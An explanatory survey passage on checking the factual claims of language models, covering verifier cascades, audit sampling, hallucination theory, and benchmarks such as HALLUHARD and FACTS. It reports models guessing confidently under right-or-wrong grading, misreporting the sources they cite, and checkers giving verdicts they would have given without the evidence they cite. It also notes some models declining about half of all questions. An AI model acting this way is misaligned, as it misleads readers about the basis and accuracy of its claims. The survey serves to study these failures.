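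In the example with 1,000 claims, 1% of the confident claims were false, so by the decision rule, checking one is worthwhile only if an error would do more than $72 of harm. A wrong dose would easily do more than that, so claims of this kind are worth checking even when the model's confidence is high. A small random sample of the other confident claims is also worth checking, because there is no other way to find out how many false claims the system leaves unchecked.

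### Choosing how thoroughly to check

A system can also save money by varying the effort it puts into each check. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a cascade, in which a cheap model judges first and passes the harder cases to an expensive one. The system splits each source document into 15-sentence pieces and picks the five most relevant to the claim. A small model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another then checks the claim against each piece. If it is more than 99% confident that a piece supports the claim, the verdict is final. A large language model judges the remaining claims.

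Screening claims with a small model first saves money on judging but not on searching. Because the small model can accept claims but not reject them, it can't raise a false alarm by itself. Its only errors are accepting false claims, which then never reach the large model. The high threshold for acceptance is meant to keep these errors rare.

In *BudgetVerify*, Jenq and Shen (2026) train a separate program to choose the level of checking. Their system answers questions about company reports, such as how much a profit margin changed between two years. Once the generator has answered, the system can return the answer as it is or have a model look for obvious slips, such as a number copied from the wrong year. The third option uses the most computation: the model solves the problem again without seeing the first answer, runs the calculation on a calculator, and compares the results.

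To train the program, Jenq and Shen ran all three options on 6,251 questions with known answers and recorded which ones ended with the right answer and how many tokens each used. The best option for a question is the one with the highest value of

correct − λ × cost

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save tokens. The program learns to predict this choice from what is visible before any check. It considers the generator's stated confidence, but also warning signs such as a question that asks for a percentage and an answer that isn't one, or a formula with no numbers to go with it. Signs like these might expose some of the errors that a confident model would let through.

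In tests on 1,147 new questions with six models, choosing the level of checking case by case gave better accuracy for the same number of tokens than using one level for everything. In some settings it was also more accurate than always using the check that used the most tokens, perhaps because that check sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. With strong models, most of the benefit came from leaving right answers unchanged.

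These results may not apply to checking claims on the web. The evidence was already in the prompt, so search errors were impossible, and each question had a single correct answer. Training also requires thousands of examples with known answers, which few organizations have for their own material.

### Checking a few claims out of many

Sometimes the budget covers checking only a few claims, and someone must decide from those whether to publish the whole text. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence such a partial check justifies. They assume that a text is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with a known number of them. A reviewer checks a random sample of claims, and the text passes if every claim in the sample is true.

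Let n be the number of claims in the text, k the number of false claims in an unreliable text, and b the number of claims the reviewer checks. The chance q that an unreliable text passes is the number of ways to choose b claims without hitting a false one, divided by the number of ways to choose any b claims:

q = (n − k choose b) / (n choose b)

Let r be the chance that the text is reliable before the audit. A reliable text always passes, so by Bayes' rule, the chance that a text is reliable after it has passed is

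r / (r + (1 − r) × q)

With two false claims and five checks, q is (5 × 4) / (10 × 9), or 22%, for a text of 10 claims and (75 × 74) / (80 × 79), or 88%, for a text of 80 claims. The table assumes even odds before the audit (r = 0.5). The last two columns show how many claims the reviewer would have to check to be 80% or 90% sure of a text that passes.

| Claims in the text | Unreliable texts that pass five checks | Chance that a passing text is reliable | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
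|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

After five successful checks of the longest text, the reviewer's confidence is barely above the initial 50%. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the length of the text, and reaching 80% confidence always requires checking about half of the claims. Adding true but trivial claims therefore makes a bad text more likely to pass, and it also raises the text's factual precision.

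How sure a reviewer needs to be depends on the stakes. If publishing a reliable text brings a benefit V and publishing an unreliable one does harm L, publishing a text that passes its checks makes sense when the chance that it is reliable is at least L / (V + L). If the harm is four times the benefit, this threshold is 80%. Five checks are then enough for a text of 10 claims but not for one of 20.

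Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial texts made from claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS, using the datasets' labels as a perfect checker. The results matched the formula closely, with 0.820 for 10 claims and 0.532 for 80. The test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether real texts fit the assumptions.

The fixed number of errors is the least realistic of these assumptions. When the number of false claims grew with the length of the text, at one in five, the chance that a passing text was reliable fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. Even odds are also a poor guess when texts differ in length. If every claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a text of 10 claims has a 90% chance of being free of errors, and a text of 80 claims has only a 45% chance. If five claims in each text are checked and found true, these figures rise to 95% and 47%, because the unchecked claims are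 still as likely to be false as before.

An imperfect checker mainly causes reliable texts to fail. With the 90% checker from before, 41% of reliable texts would fail a five-claim audit because of at least one false alarm. A pass would also be slightly weaker evidence of reliability, with the figure for 10 claims falling from 0.82 to 0.78.

Reviewers can improve on random sampling if they know where errors tend to be. If both false claims in a text of 80 are among the 20 that look most doubtful, checking five of those 20 is as informative as checking five claims in a text of 20, and a pass raises the chance of reliability to 0.64. But if the model that ranked the claims gave both false ones high confidence scores, they fall outside those 20 and the reviewer never checks them. Every unreliable text then passes, so a pass doesn't change the chance that a text is reliable.

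## Can a model check claims from its own knowledge?

The checker and the generator have usually been trained on much the same text, and sometimes they are the same model. Searching to check a claim can therefore seem redundant. If the checker can judge the claim correctly from its training, the search is unnecessary, and the generator should have got the claim right in the first place. If the checker can't, the generator probably couldn't either, so it should have searched or left the claim out.

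Language models can be better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one, just as people often recognize a name they can't recall. Where this generation-verification gap exists, a second look can catch errors even without a search. The argument above leaves out this possibility because it rests on the assumption that a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

### Recognition comes before recall

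It is easy to see why checking a sudoku is easier than solving one. The reason is less obvious for facts, because nobody can work out a birthday by reasoning. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) suggest in *The Future of Facts* that checking a fact is easier for a model than producing it because a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer must be picked from the model's whole vocabulary.

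To see how the gap develops, they taught 150 invented facts to eight open models, two sizes from each of four families. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, and they tested the models after every pass through the sentences. For one question, the models had to name the cure. For two others, they were given a right or a wrong candidate and had to say whether it was the cure.

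In all four families, the models learned to judge candidates before they could supply the answer. For a time, they could judge well above chance but almost never produced the right name. This gap usually closed with more training, though it never did for one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

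Recognition has a drawback when facts change. When the training sentences switched to a new answer, the models soon gave only the new one but still accepted the old one. The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and news reports seldom include one either. A checker that relies on memory may therefore approve an outdated claim that it would not have written.

Commercial models show some signs of the same thing. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart, in a particular week. The models were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held that position a week earlier or later.

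These models are also better at judging than supplying real facts that the web covers only moderately well. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 supplied the right final score half the time, but when given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged a right and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time, assuming that its two verdicts are independent. The gap between judging and supplying was small for stock market closing prices, which the models mostly got right, and for the oldest lottery numbers, which they could neither supply nor judge.

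Cheaper versions of a model tend to be worse at judging claims. Developers often make them by training small models to imitate large ones, and Davidson and colleagues found that this preserved the acceptance of true statements better than the rejection of false ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model they tested, declined to answer most questions about poorly covered facts but still gave verdicts on claims about them.

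### A model's own mistakes are harder to catch

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that models gained almost no accuracy on factual questions by filtering their own answers. The researchers had models answer each question 128 times, rate their own answers, and keep only the highly rated ones. They define the gap as the resulting rise in accuracy. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions set, the largest model, Qwen2-72B, answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering added 0.3 percentage points. No model in its family gained as much as one point. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%.

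Song, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a trivia question only if it learned the fact in training, and that judging the answer adds little because it relies on the same fact. The basketball results seem to conflict with this. If GPT-5.4 judged its own scores as well as it judged the ones it was given, dropping those it rejected would raise the share of correct scores from 50% to 87%.

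The two studies used different models and facts, but the more important difference is probably where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues created them by altering the correct score, while Song, Zhang and colleagues used the model's own wrong answers, which are the ones it already finds most plausible. A model checking its own text also has to catch its own errors, so the basketball figures are likely to overstate how well it would do.

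A different model may check claims better than the model that wrote them. When Song, Zhang and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, filtering the answers helped more as the judge got larger and less as the generator got larger. A strong model may therefore be able to use its own knowledge to catch a weaker model's errors, although different models also share some errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a link between the two abilities. They turn a language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. They test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are false ones chosen at random. Then

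generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. For a birthday, V/E is under 1%, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Ordinary training on large amounts of text tends to make δ small. When V/E and δ are both small, and the judge is wrong about 10% of the statements, the model will generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

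The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. First, the judge may accept false statements, each of which the model generates with probability above 1/E. Second, the judge may reject true statements. If δ is small, the model gives all the rejected statements about the same total probability as they have in the training text. Each true statement among them gets at most 1/E, so the true ones total at most V/E. The rest of that probability falls on false statements, which the model will sometimes write.

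The inequality works in only one direction. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones must generate errors, but one that can tell them apart may still generate many. The theorem also applies to models before they are trained to act as assistants, and the errors to be judged are random. A model might strongly favor one wrong date for someone's birthday. When judging, it would reject the other 363 wrong dates, or 99.7% of all wrong dates, but accept the one it is likely to write. A model could therefore do well on altered scores and still miss its own mistakes.

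### What no amount of thinking can supply

Some facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to recognize them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after that training. Their reasoning comes from a statistical method, partly due to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more they haven't seen. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it.

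Reasoning for longer doesn't fill such holes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a lower bound on wrong answers for a model that can compute as long as it likes but receives no new information:

share answered wrongly ≥ share answered − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Here m is the number of equally likely answers and I is the information, in bits, that the model has about the right one. Suppose a model knows 35% of a group's birthdays and has no information about the others. With 365 possible dates, I is about 3 bits, and the last term is 47%. If the model answers 90% of the questions, it must give wrong answers to at least 43% of all the questions. In practice it would do worse, since it could get only slightly more than 35% right.

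For a true-or-false verdict, m is 2 and the formula sets no limit, so it doesn't rule out a gap between recognition and recall. But Davidson and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped little there either. It didn't make GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 models meaningfully better at supplying facts or at judging them overall, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong candidates.

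The second half of the duplication argument therefore fails for rare facts and for events after the models' training ended. The generator and the checker may both lack this information, and a search is useful because it supplies what neither has. The argument does show that the generator could have run the search first.

### Why a model writes what it doesn't know

A model that lacks a fact may give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

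"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the way developers test their models for encouraging them to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so a developer who trains for high scores also trains the model to guess. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts nine. At exactly 90% confidence the expected score is then 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for declining to answer. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess under right-or-wrong grading, because a guess can still raise the score when the search finds nothing useful.

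Models with equal knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that asks models to describe people, places and other things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description 38.8% of the time. Llama gave a wrong one 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%. Gemma guessed on 96% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Llama on 49%. Models can also be too cautious. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all the questions.

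When a model guesses, it may leave signs that a check without search can find, such as the changing birthdays. A generator that declines when it is unsure makes fewer of these errors than one that guesses freely, so the check has less to find. A larger share of the errors it still makes are probably ones it states consistently and with confidence.

### Looking for the signs without a search

The simplest way to check a claim without retrieval is to ask a model whether the claim is true. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the claim's words, or the numbers it computes internally as it processes them. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using three small open models.

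Their own method, INTRA, uses the model's internal numbers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. For each of the middle layers, INTRA averages the lists for the claim's tokens, giving more weight to tokens that proved informative in training. A simple classifier then turns each average into a probability that the claim is true, and a weighted sum combines these probabilities into one score. The classifiers were trained on labeled claims from only one of the nine sets.

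The table gives each method's ROC-AUC, the percent chance that the method scores a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing gets 50 and a perfect checker gets 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with search results | 77.7 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| INTRA, no search | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 73.3 |
| Asking the model, no search | 74.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
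| Probability of the claim's words, no search | 70.9 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, no search | – | – | – | 84.0 |

INTRA matched the search method with Llama but fell well short of it with the other two models. It took about a twentieth of the time, partly because the model doesn't write out its reasoning. That speed makes it attractive for training, where a program may have to score millions of claims.

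GPT-4.1, a large model, did better without search than small models did with it. A developer choosing between a better model and a search tool might well choose the model. But the comparison doesn't show that a large model has nothing to gain from searching, because the search method read only five result snippets per claim and Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 with search.

ROC-AUC is a poor guide to how a checker would perform in use, but it can be roughly converted into the share of false claims caught. If the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, and the checker is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of true claims, then an ROC-AUC of 84.0 corresponds to catching about 55% of false claims, 77.5 to about 42%, and 73.3 to about 34%. If 5% of claims were false, even GPT-4.1 would raise more than three false alarms for every error it caught. These methods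 are better suited to choosing which claims to search for than to giving a final verdict.

They are also predictably weaker on some kinds of claims. The probability of a claim's words was a poor guide for the least-known people and things, but it improved as the subject's popularity increased. Asking the model worked better for obscure subjects, but models refused or gave a similar non-answer in up to 58% of cases when claims were in languages other than English. INTRA was the best method at every level of popularity, though this test used held-out claims from the same dataset as its training claims.

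A developer who controls the generator can look for these signs while it writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes, small classifiers that read the generator's internal numbers and flag names and other specific items it has probably made up. In long answers, simple probes had an ROC-AUC above 85, and probes that also adjusted a small part of the model exceeded 89. A measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word reached only 71 to 74. At a 10% false alarm rate, the best probes caught about two thirds of the invented items.

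That is better than INTRA's average, although the two tests used different material. The probe's task is also easier, because it monitors the model that is generating the text, in context, while INTRA is given a single claim that may have come from anywhere. The best probes scored above 96 on short trivia answers, so long answers are still harder. Probes need the generator's internals, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually share with outsiders.

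Anyone can compare repeated answers, however. The generator answers the same question several more times, and a claim that keeps coming back is more likely to be true. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways of doing this for long texts. In the simplest, a second model estimates how likely it is that each new answer implies the claim, and the score is the average over the m new answers:

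confidence in a claim = (1/m) × the sum of P(new answer implies the claim)

Suppose four of five new answers clearly give the same birthplace as the original, so each gets a probability of 0.95, and the fifth doesn't mention it, so it gets 0.05. The confidence is the average, 0.77. A true but minor detail can get a low score because the other answers leave it out. One variant avoids this by counting only contradictions, but then an invented detail that no other answer mentions also passes.

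More elaborate methods also split the new answers into claims, link claims and answers in a network, or turn each claim into a question that the model answers repeatedly. The simple method did as well as these or better. Scoring single claims generally gave better results than scoring whole sentences, and removing the low-scoring claims was highly effective at making answers more factual. This approach reduces searches but not model calls. Checking an answer with 35 claims against five new answers requires generating five more texts and making 175 comparisons.

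Comparing a model's repeated answers exposes guesses, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave, but not an error that the model repeats every time. A model that learned the name of a company's previous chief executive will give that name in every answer. This method is also hard to apply to a claim from an unknown source, because there is no original question to ask again.

### Does a checker use the evidence it is given?

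The same stored knowledge can interfere when the checker does search. If the checker reads a passage but gives the verdict it would have given anyway, a reader who sees the passage cited will mistakenly think the verdict is based on it.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the evidence. A model received a claim with a set of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences it had used. The researchers then removed the cited sentences and ran the check again, up to four times. Annotators had labeled every claim as supported or contradicted, but once the evidence is gone, the correct verdict is "not enough information".

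The table shows how often the models still gave the annotators' original label on claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based set. After the removals, a low figure is good.

| Model | All evidence | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ordinary training | 96% | 86% | 86% |
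| Llama 3.1-8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that existing models rely more on memory than on the evidence. Their figures support a weaker conclusion for some models, since Gemini and Qwen almost always dropped their original verdict eventually. The results after one removal also overstate the problem, because a model may cite one sentence that supports its verdict and leave another in place. That is less likely after four removals, when GPT-4o-mini still gave its original verdict for about a fifth of all claims and Llama for about a quarter.

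The fifth row is more worrying. Ordinary training on claims with their evidence raised Llama's accuracy from 83% to 96%, but it also made the model respond almost the same way whether or not the evidence was there. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this problem. Every training example included the evidence, so the model never learned to withhold a verdict without it.

For the last row, Deng and colleagues trained the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, with "not enough information" as the correct answer when the evidence was missing. This made the verdicts depend on the evidence, with almost no loss of accuracy on FEVER. On a set of climate claims, the model scored 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training, so some of the accuracy after ordinary training may have come from memory or from answering "not enough information" less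 often.

Removing evidence shows whether a checker needs it, but a harder test is to give the model evidence that contradicts what it has learned. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first had seven models judge claims several times without evidence. They then gave each model false evidence if its verdict was right and real evidence if it was wrong. GPT-4o had written the false evidence by changing names or meanings in the real evidence. A good checker would keep its right verdicts and correct its wrong ones.

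The next table covers claims on which a model gave the same verdict every time. Sun and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of confidence. The last column is for true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models wrongly rejected.

| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict, given true evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict on a recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
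| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama 3-8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

No model corrected even half of its confident errors in the second column, although the prompt contained the evidence it needed. All seven did better on errors where their verdicts had varied. DeepSeek-V3, for example, corrected 67% of those. This is a problem when the same model generates and checks the text, because it is least likely to correct the errors it states most confidently.

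Oddly, some models resisted true evidence but gave in to false evidence. Llama 3-8B abandoned 70% of its right verdicts when shown false evidence, but only 31% of its wrong ones when shown true evidence. One possible reason is that the false evidence, which a language model wrote for the purpose, contradicted the claim more plainly than real articles do. The high scores on recent events may be misleading because every claim in that set was true, so a model that accepts any claim with a related passage next to it would score close to 100%.

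Most of these models are small or old, and size seems to help. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version was much better than the smaller ones at accepting true evidence while resisting false evidence. The claims were also harder than the simple sports claims Walters and colleagues used, since most came from political fact-checks and online rumors.

Sun and colleagues also tried to choose between the model's memory and the evidence case by case. Their program runs the model five times with the evidence and five times without it. It uses the verdict based on the evidence unless the verdicts from memory are clearly more consistent. When half of the evidence was false, this method was 57% to 63% accurate with the six models they tried, compared with 50% for guessing. Consistency is a weak guide here because a model can be as consistent about an error as about a fact.

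## If the generator has already searched, what does a second search add?

A checker that uses the same model and search engine as the generator is likely to find the same outdated pages and misread the same passages. If a more careful reading would have caught an error, the generator could have done that reading before it wrote the sentence, so the page would only have to be read once.

Shared errors hurt a checker badly because they reduce the number of errors it catches but not the number of false alarms. Let D₀ be the detection rate for errors that have nothing to do with the checker's own weaknesses, and s the share of false claims that it is bound to approve because it makes the same mistake. The detection rate is then

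D = (1 − s) × D₀

At a base rate of 5%, the checker from the earlier examples catches 45 errors in 1,000 claims and raises 95 false alarms. If s is 0.5, it catches only about 22 errors and raises the same number of false alarms. A 20-cent check is then worthwhile only if the average error does at least $28 of harm, up from $14. Detection rates from tests with planted errors, where s is probably close to zero, may therefore be too optimistic.

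### How many errors survive a search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors that remain after a model has searched, using 950 difficult questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation contained three answers. The models being tested were instructed to cite a source for every factual statement.

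GPT-5-mini judged the answers. It extracted the claims that came with a citation and ran up to five searches for each. Unlike SAFE, it could open web pages and PDFs and read the full text. A program then selected the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A claim counted as an error if the cited source didn't exist as described or didn't fully support the claim. For programming, GPT-5-mini instead read the whole answer and looked for packages or functions that don't exist. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 questions from each of the other three subjects and sampled five claims per answer.

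The table gives the error rates for two models, with and without web search. The figures are percentages of claims, except for programming, where they are percentages of answers.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
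| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average error rate, but nearly all the improvement came from research and medicine. Opus's programming answers got slightly worse with search, and so did GPT-5.2's legal answers.

These rates are far higher than the 1% to 10% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5, partly because the questions are harder and partly because the standard is much stricter. An error here means the cited source doesn't back the claim, which may still be true. For example, one answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on letting students struggle, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the sample questions weren't in the book, although the human annotators accepted it. The judge also rejected a reference because the article ended on page 645 and the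 citation gave 644. Claims without a citation aren't counted.

### The right source, misreported

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the total error rate gives the rate of claims that correctly cite a real source but aren't supported by it.

| Model | All errors | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported content |
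|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

(The published rates of unsupported content are higher. With search they are 29.5% for Opus, down from 83.9%, and 51.6% for GPT-5.2, down from 73.8%. The judge's instructions count the content as unsupported whenever the reference is wrong, so these rates include most of the wrong references too.)

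Search removed most of the wrong references. With search, misreporting of real sources made up about three quarters of Opus's remaining errors and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's. The share of GPT-5.2's claims that misreport a real source barely changed, but this understates the improvement a little, because search also gave the model many more correct references to report. Among claims with a correct reference, the share with unsupported content fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

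One of the misreported sources was the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model cited the paper correctly but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when they must have answers that don't change over time. Anyone who checked only that the paper exists, or read a snippet about how difficult the questions are, would have missed the error.

Part of the trouble may be that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links their searches returned, as Fan and colleagues report. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to open and summarize. Opus's lower error rate may therefore be partly due to its choice of sources. When a generator cited a PDF it couldn't open, the judge had read text that the generator hadn't, so the second search did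 more than repeat the first.

A checker for text of this kind should put most of its effort into reading the sources and little into confirming that they exist. Its accuracy then depends on how well it reads. Two postgraduates labeled about 120 claims from ten research answers, and the full-text judge matched their agreed verdicts on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The postgraduates matched each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. SAFE, which is given only snippets, matched the agreed verdicts on 81.8% of content. In half of the cases where SAFE was wrong and the full-text judge was right, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim. In law, a person reviewed 100 of the full-text judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content.

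Most disagreements about content concerned how closely a claim must follow the source's wording, and the judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Even if all these disagreements had gone in one direction, Opus's fall from 84% to 30% would still be real. The exact level of the remaining errors is much less certain.

The models in this test are from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5.2 without reasoning or search averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier.

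### Short questions with and without search

*HALLUHARD* tests long answers with citations. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025), a test suite from Google DeepMind, includes two sets of short questions. One tests memory, with questions such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. In the other, models all get the same search tool and answer questions that take several steps, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first.

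The next table separates wrong answers from refusals, because a checker has nothing to catch when a model declines to answer.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |

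In the table, four models with very different memories had fairly similar error rates once they could search, at roughly 10% to 13%. Subtracting one column from another doesn't give the effect of search, because the questions differ. Cheng and colleagues kept a memory question only if five open models had all failed it, and a search question only if Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer it without searching. A Gemini model that did search had also failed some of the search questions.

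Newer results are only slightly higher. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search in March, about two points above Gemini 3 Pro in both cases.

Both sets leave out facts that are likely to change. That makes the scores easier to maintain, but it also excludes the outdated pages that a generator and a checker are most likely to both retrieve.

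A third part of the suite supplies the document and asks for a long answer based only on it, which rules out search failures. An answer passes if the document supports every claim in it and it properly addresses the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Opus 4.5 62.1%. These scores at first seem to confirm that models misreport sources even when given the text.

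But the judges are too unreliable for that. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade every answer, and the score is the average of their grades. Cheng and colleagues tested both on 320 answers that people had labeled. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini caught 33 of the 68 answers with unsupported content and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 good ones. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. If the judges made mistakes at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model that never misreported anything would score about 78%, only four points above the leader. The scores may still rank the models correctly, but they are a poor measure of how often the best ones misreport a document.

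These judges gave one verdict on each whole answer, which may be why they did much worse than the claim-by-claim judge in *HALLUHARD*. The two tests use different material, so their results are only roughly comparable.

### Would the money do more good in the writing?

Even a check that catches errors may be a poor use of money if the generator could have avoided them for less. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared checking an answer with allowing a longer first attempt, though without search and mostly on mathematics. In some runs, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, attempted each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens and then checked its own answer. It had to devise at least two tests, such as putting the answer back into the equation, and was told to change the answer only if a test failed. In other runs, the model had twice the token limit for its first attempt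 and did no check.

MATH500 and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens used per question in brackets.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt | 59.0% (4,313) | 93.4% (1,180) | 76.5% (2,234) |
| Short attempt, always checked | 75.5% (8,125) | 93.4% (2,932) | 72.3% (4,794) |
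| Short attempt, checked selectively | 76.3% (7,104) | 94.5% (1,335) | – |
| Longer attempt, no check | 76.0% (5,124) | 94.5% (1,157) | – |

Selective checking, which used a small model to predict when a check would help, beat checking everything. But the longer first attempt was about as accurate and used 28% fewer tokens on MATH500. Dip and colleagues conclude that developers should find the right budget for the first attempt and only then add checks, for example when they need a record of why an answer changed.

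Much of the gain from checking came from attempts that were unfinished. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 short attempts were cut off before finishing, and checking raised accuracy on those from 16% to 53%. On the attempts that had finished, checking all of them lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. On CommonsenseQA, checking changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and corrected only about 1.8%.

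This is fairly strong evidence against having a model reconsider a finished answer with no new information, but it is much less relevant to checking an answer against sources. A longer attempt at a mathematics problem can produce a missing step. More reasoning can't supply a missing fact, so for factual text the equivalent is more searching and reading before the model writes.

*HALLUHARD* offers a hint of how reasoning and search affect error rates. On the legal questions, without search, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Some reasoning helped a lot, but more of it helped unevenly. Opus's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level, but fell to 33.0% with search. Greater effort also led both models to cite more sources and make more claims, which leaves more to check.

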